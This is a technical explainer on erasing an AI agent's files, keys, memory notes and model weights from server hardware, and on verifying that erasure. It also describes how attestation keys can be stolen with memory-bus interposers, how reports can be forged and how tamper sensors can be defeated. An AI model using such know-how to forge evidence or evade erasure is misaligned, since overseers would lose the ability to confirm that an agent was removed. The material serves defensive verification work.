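The maintenance agent's files fill only a tiny part of the data drives, but no ordinary command reliably erases just those files. Firmware that scrubs individual pages would help, but in the three-bit chips common today, scrubbing disturbs valid data nearby. In *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*, Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter write called PULSE that causes less damage. However, it leaves some traces of the old data, and a drive's manufacturer would have to build it into the firmware.

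The practical approach is to copy everything worth keeping to another machine and then erase the drives completely. The copy must leave out the agent's files, or the operator will restore them with everything else. Evidence the operator has to preserve goes to sealed storage.

The operator then starts the tray from a trusted external drive, because the boot SSD also needs erasing and can't run the operating system while that happens. The operator also needs to take the RAID array apart so that each data drive receives its own erase command. Skipping one drive would leave about a quarter of every large file in place. A file of a few kilobytes, such as the agent's plan, may be stored entirely on one drive.

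On all five drives, the operator runs Sanitize with block erase and waits for each drive to report that it has finished. They then fill the drives with random data and run Sanitize again. They use random data because some drives compress what they store, so a long run of zeros might take up hardly any flash. If the drives will leave the company after holding a secret model, the operator should also destroy them. If a drive is too damaged to accept commands, destruction is the only option, because its chips may still be readable.

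The network cards and management controllers also have their own flash, often soldered to the board. Some of it holds firmware, and some may hold logs. If the manufacturer provides no erase command, the operator can replace the part or reinstall the firmware, though reinstalling may leave old data behind.

### Checkpoints on shared storage

AI companies often save checkpoints to storage shared by many servers, so that a job can restart on a different machine. In a public cloud, the same drives may also hold other customers' data. Running Sanitize on one of these drives would erase their data too.

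Shared storage adds another translation table above the one in each drive. The storage system splits a checkpoint into pieces, stores several copies or some recovery data in case a drive fails, and records where everything went. When a customer overwrites the checkpoint, the system may write the new version to different drives. The old pieces stay where they are until the storage system reuses their space and, after that, each drive's garbage collection erases them. A customer can't see either process or find out when it has finished.

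NVMe drives can be divided into *namespaces*, which look like separate drives to the operating system. Giving each customer a namespace helps a little, because the NVMe Format command can erase one without touching the rest. But the manufacturer chooses how the command erases data, and large storage systems usually mix customers' data within a namespace.

The provider could move the other customers' data off the drives, sanitise them and put them back into service. This is reasonable for a few drives after a serious incident, but it becomes expensive when a checkpoint is spread across hundreds of drives. It also works only if the provider's records show where all the pieces went, including those on drives it has since replaced.

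Replaced drives are a risk because they may still hold data. Buddhanoy cites a report in which the data-erasure company Blancco found recoverable data on 42% of used SSDs sold on eBay, although the sellers had described them as sanitised. A customer with sensitive checkpoints should ask what happens to failed drives as well as to deleted files.

The most practical way to erase a single customer's data on shared drives is to encrypt it under a separate key from the start and destroy that key when erasure is required.

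## Erasing data by destroying its encryption key

Encryption uses a secret number, the *key*, to turn data into *ciphertext*, which looks random to anyone without the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long. If the operator has encrypted all 15.36 TB on the example tray's data drives under one such key, destroying the key makes all of that data unreadable. The ciphertext stays on the flash, but the key has about 10^77 possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

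This method, cryptographic erase, also works on copies that the operator can't reach or has forgotten. Stale flash pages, retired blocks, old backups and failed drives a cloud provider has replaced all contain ciphertext, and reading any of them would require the same destroyed key.

### What has to be true first

Encryption must start before the first write. If an operator turns it on for a drive that already holds a month of logs, the software writes encrypted versions to new flash pages, and the readable originals stay in the stale pages.

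The key must also be random, because an attacker who can predict it doesn't need a copy. In *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026) tested 38 *self-encrypting drives*, which encrypt everything they store under a key that the drive generates and never releases. The researchers requested 1 MB of random data from each drive, and seven drives failed a statistical test of the output. About one sound drive in ten would fail this test by chance, but six of the seven were plainly defective, including two Lenovo drives that returned the same sequence of values from 0 to 32 at every request. The drives may not use the same generator for their encryption keys, and an outsider can't check whether they do.

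Destroying the key erases the data only if no other copy of the key exists. Companies often keep a spare in case an employee loses a password, and key servers have backups. A program that uses the key holds it in RAM, and the system can copy it from there to swap or a crash dump. A customer who uses a cloud provider's key service can't inspect that service's backups. NIST's revised sanitisation guidelines (2025) clarify when cryptographic erase may be acceptable with such externally managed keys.

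The cipher has to stay unbroken for as long as the data matters, because an attacker can copy the ciphertext now and wait. A model's weights may lose most of their value in a few years, but a customer's medical details in an agent's notes could stay sensitive for decades. AES with a 256-bit key has a large safety margin, since even a quantum computer running the best known general search method would need about 2^128 steps to find the key.

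The last condition, that the firmware does what the manufacturer claims, has failed often enough to need its own discussion below.

### A key hierarchy for one agent

If an operator encrypts all the data with one key, destroying that key erases all of it. To erase only some of the data, the operator needs several keys, arranged so that each one encrypts the keys below it.

On the example tray, a security chip could hold a *root key*, which the chip uses on request but never releases. The maintenance agent has its own key, which is encrypted with the root key and stored on the SSDs. Each of the agent's 200 sessions has a key encrypted with the agent key, and so do its memory files and vector database. If the model were secret, its weights would have a separate key encrypted directly with the root key, because every agent on the tray uses them.

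| Key destroyed | What becomes unreadable | What remains readable |
|---|---|---|
| One session's key | That session's transcript, tool outputs and saved KV cache | The other sessions, and notes the agent wrote about this one |
| Agent key | All the agent's sessions, memory files and database | The weights and other agents' files |
| Model key | The weights stored on this tray | Copies of the weights on other machines, and the agents' files |
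| Root key | Everything above | Copies made under other keys, and data in working memory |

Destroying a session key takes more than deleting it. The SSD may keep a stale copy of the encrypted session key, which anyone with the agent key can decrypt. The operator therefore has to replace the keys above it as well:

1. Create a new agent key, and re-encrypt the keys of the other 199 sessions and of the memory files under it.
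2. Create a new root key in the security chip, and re-encrypt the new agent key and any other keys that were directly under the old root key.
3. Have the chip overwrite the old root key, and clear the old keys from RAM.

The old agent key exists only in encrypted form, under a root key that has been destroyed, so the stale session key is useless. This method rewrites a few kilobytes of keys and none of the data. It works only if the chip actually overwrites its own storage. For this overwriting step, NIST refers to the zeroisation rules in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic devices.

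Some systems avoid storing session keys by computing each one from the agent key and the session number. Destroying such a session key does not erase the session's data, because the system can compute the key again.

### Erasing an agent's notes along with their sources

Destroying a session key leaves the agent's notes about that session readable, and an operator usually can't tell which notes contain information from it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a scheme called LinEra that makes such notes unreadable without anyone having to find them.

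LinEra records the *parents* of each note, meaning everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the note. It doesn't try to guess which parts the model used. This includes many records that had no influence on the note, but it can't miss one that did, as long as the software sees the whole prompt. LinEra then computes the note's key from the keys of all its parents:

**key of a note = hash(keys of all its parents, the note's own secret value)**

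If one parent's key is gone, nobody can compute the note's key, or the key of any later note based on it.

The scheme still has to stop someone from recomputing the key of a deleted message. It generates the secret values from a binary tree. Hashing the value at the top with a 0 gives the left branch, and hashing it with a 1 gives the right. This repeats for 32 levels, and the value at the end of each path belongs to one record. A hash can't be run backwards, so a value lower in the tree doesn't reveal the one above it.

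A tree with only three levels would have eight records. To forget record 010, the software computes and keeps the values at 1, 00 and 011, then destroys the value at the top. The three remaining values can produce the other seven records' values, but not the one for 010. Cryptographers call this *puncturing*. In the full 32-level tree, each puncture adds at most 32 values of 40 bytes. Someone who later steals every file, every backup and the current secret still can't open the forgotten message or the notes based on it.

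LinEra stores search vectors in encrypted groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all the records in it. When the operator erases one record, the software rebuilds the group without it, and old copies of the group become unreadable.

Ameur and colleagues tested the scheme on ten long conversations with 71 planted secrets, such as door codes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the agent's notes and copied 60 secrets into them word for word. The researchers then deleted the original messages and gave an attacker all the files and current keys.

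| Deletion method | Secrets the attacker learned something about |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each record | 67 of 71 |
| A key for every five sessions, replaced after a deletion | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar records as parents | 13 of 71 (topic only) |
| LinEra, counting the whole prompt | 0 of 71 |

The full version also erases many harmless notes. If an operator forgets a fraction *p* of all messages, a note based on *f* messages survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 1% forgotten, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 messages has a 16% chance. When the model summarised whole sessions and reread older summaries, its notes drew on an average of 181.5 messages, though the number varied widely. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes, and the agent's score for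 answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8.

Rewriting the lost notes from the remaining messages took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. Limiting the model to taking notes on four messages at a time worked better. Forgetting 1% then erased 3.8% of the notes, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects deletion requests should keep the note-taking prompt short. By default, the open-source memory software mem0 shows the model its last ten messages. In a run of 60 messages with LinEra added, forgetting the secrets left only 3 of 130 notes.

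Speed isn't a serious obstacle. With a million stored records, one deletion took about 9 milliseconds.

The guarantee is proved mathematically, so it doesn't depend on how often a particular model copies secrets, but the proof makes several assumptions. It doesn't cover RAM at the moment of deletion, the model's weights or any copies someone made earlier. If the user repeated the door code in another message, that message survives. The record of which note came from which message is unencrypted, so an attacker can see that something existed.

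The weakest point in practice may be the secret from which LinEra computes its keys. An old copy makes everything the operator has erased since then readable again. The test software saved each new version of the secret to a file and renamed that file over the old one, which can leave the old version in a stale page on an SSD. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a hardware security module or in a file sealed by a security chip. With a sealed file, the chip must also reject earlier versions.

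None of this is necessary to erase the maintenance agent completely, since destroying its agent key makes all its notes unreadable. LinEra is useful when an agent has to keep working after part of its memory is erased.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

A self-encrypting drive offers cryptographic erase with a single command, but the operator can't see how the firmware handles the key. Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of drives made by three manufacturers between 2014 and 2018 (*Self-Encrypting Deception*, 2019). On many models they could recover all the data without knowing any secret, as Meijer explains in a talk on the same research, also titled *Self-encrypting deception*. That is possible only if the drive stores everything needed for decryption, so the password on such a drive blocks access to the key but isn't needed to compute it.

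If a drive really destroys its key, bypassing the password no longer helps an attacker. But the same researchers also found that a drive may first store its key unprotected, then write an encrypted version once the user sets a password. Wear levelling can put the new version in a different place and leave the old one readable, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. A drive that handles keys this way could also leave one behind after a cryptographic erase.

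Brož and colleagues looked for traces that survive a key change. They filled part of each drive with ones, had the drive replace its key, and read the same area again. Newer drives returned zeros, which made the test impossible. Some older drives decrypted the old ciphertext with the new key, which should have produced random-looking data, but five drives produced repeating patterns.

The cause was a mistake in how these drives applied the cipher. Drives are supposed to mix each sector's position into the encryption, so that two sectors with the same content look different once encrypted. The two Lenovo drives mixed in the same value for every sector, and the other three reused values within small areas. An attacker could learn which sectors had held identical content, but could not read it. The researchers consider the practical danger very limited. In an agent's files, the flaw might reveal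 blank areas or duplicated blocks.

A more basic mistake is to buy a drive that doesn't encrypt data and so has no key to destroy. Of the 54 drives the researchers first collected, 12 supported only Pyrite2, a standard that provides a password but no encryption. The researchers repeatedly found Pyrite2 drives marketed as having hardware encryption.

Fixes have been uneven. TechSpot reported that Crucial had released new firmware for all its affected drives and Samsung had updated its T3 and T5 portable drives. Samsung recommended software encryption for its EVO drives instead. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, also lists Western Digital as affected, while Seagate stated that its self-encrypting drives were not affected.

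Micron fixed one problem that Brož and colleagues reported, which could have left part of a protected area unencrypted. For the drives with surviving patterns, the researchers learned that the flaws were already known or that support had ended. They expect drives with faulty firmware to stay in use. They tested only laptop and desktop drives, so their results don't give a failure rate for the tray's server SSDs.

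One suggestion is to add software encryption on top of the drive's own. This also helps with erasure because the operator can destroy two independent keys. Anyone who finds a hidden copy of the drive's key can then recover only data that is still encrypted by the software.

### Why data in use stays exposed

Destroying the model key on a running tray wouldn't interrupt the agent. The server decrypted the weights when it loaded them into HBM, and they have to stay readable there while the model runs. The KV cache and the prompts in server RAM also have to stay readable.

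The keys may also be in RAM. Software disk encryption needs its key there for every read and write, and a cold-boot attack can recover it. A self-encrypting drive keeps its key inside the drive, but Brož and colleagues point out that operating systems, including Linux, store the drive's password in memory so that the machine can wake from sleep. An unlocked drive also stays unlocked if an attacker moves its data cable to another computer without interrupting its power.

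Cryptographic erase can therefore replace overwriting a drive, but the operator still has to clear working memory separately. The operator also needs to keep swap, crash dumps and temporary files on encrypted storage from the start. Otherwise, the system will write readable data from RAM to the drive.

### Erasing keys when someone opens the machine

An operator can't give a stolen machine an erase command, so manufacturers build devices that destroy their own keys when sensors detect tampering.

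FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that protect keys, requires strong physical defences at its highest rating, level 4. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Both companies publish little about how their defences work. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers broke an older IBM one.

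A typical enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes, so they might also pick up an attempt to freeze the memory.

The device keeps its keys in registers that need power to hold their contents, and a battery powers them when the main supply is off. When the device detects an intrusion, it overwrites the registers. This method suits keys much better than terabytes of data, because erasing a few dozen bytes takes almost no time or energy.

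In another design, which needs no battery, the device calculates its key from tiny physical irregularities in the mesh. Damaging the mesh changes the result, so the key is lost. Petrie and Aarne warn that this calculation might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors. The key also has to be in ordinary registers whenever the device uses it.

### Proposals for AI accelerators

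*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would put similar protection around AI accelerators, mainly so that countries or companies can prove their chips follow agreed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an enclosure that contains a GPU, its memory and a separate processor that checks the rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and permanently disables the GPU.

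Disabling the GPU doesn't necessarily erase the data in the HBM next to the processor. The proposed ways to disable it include blowing many tiny fuses in the chip, sending a surge of voltage through it and igniting a heat-producing material on its surface. Overwriting the HBM takes power, and GPUs of this type can draw 1,200 watts each, which a battery meant for sensors couldn't supply. If the GPU encrypted its HBM under a key held inside the enclosure, it could destroy that key instead of overwriting the memory.

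The technology isn't ready. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research, placed the components between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Its goal was level 7 or above, with convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that new chips with these functions built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. An enclosure added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner.

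Heat is one obstacle to protecting AI chips from tampering. GPUs produce far more heat than the security devices on sale today, and any opening for air or coolant could let an attacker in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that no standard yet exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips.

Confidence in existing enclosures has also fallen. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best ones. A year later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that current tamper protection may not be good enough for high-stakes international agreements.

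### False alarms and attackers who cut the power

A tamper sensor that is too sensitive destroys keys when no one has tampered with the hardware. Large swings in GPU temperature can upset the sensor's calibration, and technicians can set it off when they replace faulty parts. In a data centre with 100,000 protected GPUs, one false alarm per thousand GPUs per year would mean about two a week. If the alarm only erases keys, the operator can reload the data from a copy elsewhere. If it also disables the GPU, the operator has to replace the GPU after each alarm.

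An attacker might set off the alarms on purpose, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the response on many devices at once. Ordinary self-encrypting drives have a small version of this problem, because anyone with the reset code printed on the label can erase the drive without a password. Brož and colleagues found many photographs online in which the code is readable. On one Western Digital model, the codes in a production batch followed a sequence, so someone with one drive could work out the code for another. An attacker still needs access to the drive to use the code, but that access can be remote.

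An attacker who wants to prevent erasure would try to cut the power first. If the tamper sensor runs only on mains power, the attacker can unplug it and then open the enclosure without being detected. A battery keeps the sensor running, but the attacker may then try to disable the battery. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response. This is simple to do when the keys are held in volatile registers, which lose their contents without power. As with other SRAM, however, extreme cold can delay that loss, and ageing can leave traces of the keys.

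Disabling a GPU without power is harder, since destroying something usually takes energy. The memo proposes a circuit that needs power to prevent the heat-producing material from igniting, so a power failure sets it off. This makes the device harder to attack, but a flat battery would also set it off when there is no attack. An operator who only needs to erase data can avoid that risk, because losing the encryption keys is enough.

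### When destroying the key is enough

Destroying the key is enough if the operator's own software encrypted the data from the first write, the only lasting copy of the root key was in a security chip, and working memory is clear. It may be the only practical way to erase old backups and checkpoints on shared storage.

The operator should also run block erase if the only encryption was the drive's own, if the drive ever held unencrypted data, or if someone may have copied the key. Block erase removes the ciphertext, so a copy of the key that turns up later can't be used to recover data from that drive. It is also worthwhile when a drive that held a secret model leaves the company, or when the data will stay sensitive for decades.

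On the example tray, the operator would stop the agent, destroy the keys, clear RAM and HBM, and then run block erase on the SSDs. If someone interrupts the work before the last step, the drives contain only ciphertext.

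## Checking an erasure when the hardware is trusted

The operator has now cleared the example tray's RAM and HBM, destroyed the encryption keys and run Sanitize on all five SSDs. To check that this worked, they must rely on the same processors, drives and firmware that did the erasing. That is reasonable if the hardware may have faults but nobody designed it to deceive them.

The July 2025 draft of NIST's revised guidelines distinguishes *verification*, which means checking that the erase operation finished properly, from *validation*, which means deciding whether the data is gone. Validation also depends on whether the method suited the device. For example, a degausser may finish normally on an SSD but leave all the data on the chips. According to Blancco, the final edition keeps this distinction and expects organisations to do both.

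| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success code from the erase command | The firmware finished without recording an error | Firmware bugs, and areas the command doesn't cover |
| Random sample read through the normal interface | No large part of the addressable space returns old data | Small files and hidden flash |
| Reading back every address | No address returns old data | Stale pages, spare flash and retired blocks |
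| Planted markers | The method worked on known files written the way the agent writes its own | Places where nobody planted a marker |
| Laboratory reading of the chips | No readable copy remains, even in hidden pages | Encrypted data, faint traces of old charge, and drives nobody took apart |
| Signed attestation | An approved wiping program ran on a genuine machine | Anything the program misses, and forged reports |

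The first five checks are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. An attestation doesn't check any more of the memory than the wiping program does, but it can convince someone who wasn't present.

### Success codes and reading back

A success code is weak evidence because it comes from the firmware that did the erasing. One drive that Wei and colleagues tested reported a successful erasure while all its data remained intact.

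A drive can report success without erasing everything, even when its firmware works as designed. NIST's draft includes a sample manufacturer's statement for an imaginary self-encrypting drive. If this drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, carries on, and reports success if nothing else went wrong. It also keeps its unencrypted logs. The draft advises buyers to ask which areas an erase command leaves out, how long it should take and how the manufacturer tested it.

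Reading back the contents would have exposed the drive in Wei's test, but a drive that returns only zeros may still hold old data. The controller can return zeros, without reading the flash, for any address missing from its translation table. A drive that cleared its table but erased nothing would therefore look the same as a properly erased one.

Reading every address also misses the spare flash, which is 124 GB (12%) of the 1,024 GB drive NIST uses as an example.

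A better test is to fill the drive with random data and read it all back. A program can generate the data from a short number called a seed and regenerate it for the comparison, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy. The drive can't compress random data, so it can return the right data only if it has stored all of it. If all 15.36 TB on the example tray match, old data can survive only in spare flash and retired blocks, which still have room for thousands of copies of the agent's files.

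The same test works for RAM and HBM, with two precautions. The program should fill the whole memory before it starts reading, because a value it has just written may be read from a cache instead of the memory itself. It should also write different data to every address. If it wrote only zeros, it wouldn't detect a fault that made two addresses point to the same cells and left other cells untouched.

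After a cryptographic erase, reading the drive back can reveal a failure but can't confirm success. If the old files are still readable, the drive didn't replace the key. If the operator finds only zeros or random-looking data, another copy of the key could still exist.

Under NIST's draft, detailed sampling of a drive's contents is unnecessary after a clear or purge unless the organisation requires it. Skipping it saves time at little risk for hundreds of identical office drives whose erase command has been reliable, but an operator erasing a secret model has good reason to require the sampling.

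### What a random sample can find

If a share *p* of the addressable space still holds old data, and the operator reads *n* randomly chosen sectors, the chance of finding at least some of it is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If a fraction *p* of the space is unerased, each sample misses the old data with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* samples miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% of the space unerased, 300 samples all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the chance of finding old data is about 95%. If only 0.1% is unerased, that chance falls to 26%.

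The table applies the formula to the example tray's data drives, with samples of 4 KB.

| What remains | Share of the space | Chance of finding it with 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 GB | 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 15 GB | 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| All the agent's own files (150 MB) | 0.001% | 0.3% | about 307,000 |
| The agent's plan (one 4 KB sector) | 0.00000003% | 1 in 12.5 million | 95% of all sectors |

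For the single sector, the operator has to read 95% of the drives without repeating any address, so they might as well read everything. At 5 GB per second per drive, reading all four at once takes about 13 minutes. Sampling makes more sense for slow disks or thousands of drives.

The operator should choose which addresses to sample at random, after the erasure. Evenly spaced samples could line up with the way the RAID array splits data across drives and miss a fault that follows the same pattern. Sampling can't check flash that has no address, however many samples the operator takes.

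### Planted markers and laboratory tests

Random samples measure how much space an erasure missed, so they are bad at finding small files. Testers can use planted markers to measure the number of missed files instead.

Before the erasure, the operator writes several hundred small marker files, each containing a different random string. They should use the same software and folders as the agent, then overwrite some of the files and delete others, as the agent would. After the erasure, they search every address for all the strings. The same formula applies, but *p* is now the share of such files that the erasure misses, and *n* is the number of markers. If the erasure misses 1% of files, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 markers survives. The 300 markers take up only 1.2 MB, and 300 random reads would have almost no chance of finding a surviving file like them. This assumes that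 each marker survives or disappears independently of the others.

The operator should also run the search before erasing anything. If that search misses the markers, perhaps because the software compresses its files, finding none afterwards doesn't show that they were erased.

This search still goes through the drive's controller, so it can't find a marker in a stale page. To find one there, a laboratory has to remove the chips and read them directly, as Wei and colleagues did. The operator can plant markers on a spare drive of the same model and firmware version, erase it in the same way as the others and send it to the laboratory. An error in the firmware's erase command would probably affect every drive of that type, so testing one drive can reveal a lot about the others.

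Examining a single drive is less useful for finding defects that affect only some drives, such as blocks that fail to erase. If 10% of a company's drives have such a defect, taking apart 20 randomly chosen drives gives an 88% chance of finding at least one defective drive.

Reading the chips in a laboratory can't confirm a cryptographic erase, and an ordinary reading misses the small differences in charge that Buddhanoy used. RAM and HBM normally lose their contents before anyone can take them apart.

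### How an attestation works

A customer who wasn't in the data centre has only the operator's word that any of these checks took place. An attestation lets the customer rely partly on the chip's manufacturer instead of entirely on the operator.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the basic arrangement. The device contains a unique key pair and has a certificate from the manufacturer confirming that the key is genuine. The device signs claims about its own state, and the *verifier*, the party that needs convincing, compares these claims with a list of what it will accept.

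Confidential computing uses this arrangement. It isolates a program and its data in a *trusted execution environment*, which the server's owner can't read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built an attestation system on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. On hardware of this kind, an attestation works as follows:

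1. The verifier sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
2. The server creates a *confidential virtual machine*, an isolated system with its own protected memory. The processor's security software computes a hash of what it loads. This resembles *measured boot*, in which each stage of a computer's startup hashes the next stage before running it. Changing a single byte of the software changes the hash.
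3. The GPU hashes its startup code and firmware and signs its own report, which also covers whether confidential mode is on. The virtual machine checks this report before it relies on the GPU.
4. The program does its work. It then places a hash of the results, the GPU's report and the verifier's number in a field of the processor's report that programs can fill in.
5. A separate protected program from Intel checks the report and signs it.
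6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with *reference values*, the hashes of hardware settings and software that it already accepts.

A matching hash shows which program ran but not whether that program does what it should. Trusted Computing Group points out that a hash is meaningful only when customers can connect it to something like an audit or published code. For a wipe, someone must have read the program and confirmed that it overwrites every address.

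A hash mismatch is also ambiguous, because a routine firmware update changes the hash too. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal could lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, so that neither can dismiss cheating as a malfunction or treat every malfunction as cheating.

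### What a report would need to prove a wipe

A program meant to wipe a whole server has to start in place of the normal operating system. It shouldn't run in a confidential virtual machine, which can write only to the memory assigned to it. A Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip on the circuit board, can store the hash of each startup stage and sign the results.

To prove a wipe, the signed report would need at least:

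- the hashes of the wiping program and of the firmware beneath it
- the identity of every processor, GPU and drive, so that the operator can't wipe a different machine
- the amount of memory installed, the address ranges the program overwrote and those it left out
- the result of reading the data back
- the verifier's random number, and evidence that no other program ran between the wipe and the report

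The drives are a weak point. Unless an SSD can sign its own report, the wiping program can only pass on the success code the drive returned.

The signed reports that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe have no standard entry for a completed wipe. Intel's report covers the software in the virtual machine and the security software that manages it, and includes a field that programs can fill in. The H100's report covers its configuration, such as its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.

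A verifier can sometimes infer a wipe from a change in the GPU's confidential mode, because the reset that switches the mode on or off also clears the GPU's memory. If one report shows the mode off and a later report from the same GPU shows it on, that would indicate a wipe in between. The wipe doesn't cover the server's RAM or drives.

A wiping program could also put a hash of its results in the field that Intel leaves free. Chantasantitam and colleagues use this field to attest to operations such as fine-tuning a model or holding a chat session, though not to wiping memory. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations.

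### Physical attacks on attestation

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret. In 2025, three sets of results showed that someone with access to the circuit board can extract such keys or read the memory meant to protect them. Each attack uses an *interposer*, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory | How it works | Protection it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
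| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data and builds a dictionary that links it to the original values | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can read and write protected data | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Extends the WireTap method to newer servers | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the manufacturers' names for their trusted execution environments. Processors with these environments always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use WireTap and Battering RAM against its attestation keys.

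The equipment for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it. The same team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Battering RAM gets around the software fixes that Intel and AMD released in response.

TEE.fail also affects GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use the stolen keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers forged an Intel report containing nonsensical hashes. The report passed Intel's signature check with the highest trust status, "UpToDate". A verifier that compared the hashes with reference values would have rejected it, but a forger can copy the right values if they are public.

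The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its products aren't meant to protect against such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position and announces no mitigations.

An owner who can open the machine may therefore be able to sign an attestation report for a wipe that never happened. They could extract the key months earlier and remove the interposer, so an inspector who opened the machine on the day of the wipe might find nothing wrong. The example tray's soldered RAM would make an interposer harder to attach than on a server with removable modules, but a determined owner has plenty of time to try.

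An attested wipe is still useful when the owner isn't under suspicion. A company wiping its own server can use one to check that malware hasn't replaced the wiping program. A cloud customer can use one too, if they trust the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware.

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes letting outsiders check physical security as well, by combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who entered the data centre. He says much of the technology exists, but nobody can write it into a law or agreement without precise standards.

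Cankaya doesn't consider attestation from commercial chips sufficient between rival countries, because it relies on the supply chain. A country is unlikely to trust a foreign chipmaker to resist the chipmaker's own government. He expects people or sensors will have to guard the hardware for the foreseeable future. Rivals can also use erasure protocols that require no trust in the machine's chips.

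### What an erasure certificate should record

A certificate records what the operator did, so that an auditor or customer can question it later. NIST's draft calls for one for each storage device, though an organisation may skip it for large numbers of devices with data of very low sensitivity. For one of the example tray's data drives, it could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device | Manufacturer, model, serial number and the company's own inventory number |
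| Type and source | Flash; data drive 2 of 4 from the example tray |
| Method | Purge |
| Technique | Block erase, random fill, second block erase |
| Tool | Name and version of the program that sent the commands |
| Verification | Success codes from both erases; full read-back of the random fill |
| Destination | Returned to service, sold or sent for destruction |
| People responsible for verification and validation | Name, job title, date, location, contact details and signature |

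The draft also allows optional entries for the data's sensitivity before and after the erasure and for the location of any backups. An operator erasing an agent should add the drive's firmware version, any errors, the marker results and a list of the encryption keys they destroyed.

A sample certificate from Oracle's Secure Eraser tool lists each component's model, serial number, size and erasure level, but its table has no column for the erasure technique. It mentions validation by "random data sampling" without giving the number of samples, so a reader can't work out what the sampling could have missed.

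The sample does give start and end times, which are 2 minutes and 21 seconds apart. Overwriting one of the example tray's 3.84 TB drives in that time would require about 27 GB per second, far faster than such a drive can write. If a certificate for the tray gave those times and listed "overwrite" as the technique, an auditor would know that something was wrong.

NIST's definition of storage media includes RAM, but the draft advises most organisations to concentrate on memory that keeps its contents without power. The operator therefore needs to add a separate record for the tray's RAM and HBM, listing the wiping program's version, how much memory it overwrote, how much it skipped, and how long the tray was without power.

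Certificates cover only the devices that someone remembered to erase. NIST recommends tracking each device from the day it arrives. For the example tray, the operator should compare the five SSD certificates with purchase and repair records, because a technician may have replaced a failed drive months ago and left the old one on a shelf with the agent's files still on it.

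## Proving erasure on a machine nobody trusts

A verifier who distrusts a machine's processors, drives and firmware can't rely on success codes, read-backs or signed reports, because the machine's owner could forge all of them. But the owner can't fit more data into the machine's memory than its capacity allows. Suppose a machine has 10 GB of writable memory in total, and the verifier sends it 10 GB of random data. If the machine can then return any part of that data on request, it must be storing all of it, which leaves no room for anything else. If it had kept 1 GB of old files, it would have had to drop 1 GB of the random data, and it couldn't rebuild the missing part because random data has no pattern.

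A protocol based on this idea is a *proof of secure erasure*, or PoSE. The machine to be erased is the *prover*. A PoSE shows that the prover itself no longer has its old data, but it doesn't rule out faint traces in the chips that a laboratory could find. An operator worried about those traces still needs the physical methods described earlier.

Researchers designed these protocols to remove malware from sensors and other cheap devices, so most of the measurements below are for a few kilobytes of memory, though the mathematics applies to memory of any size.

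### Filling the memory and reading it back

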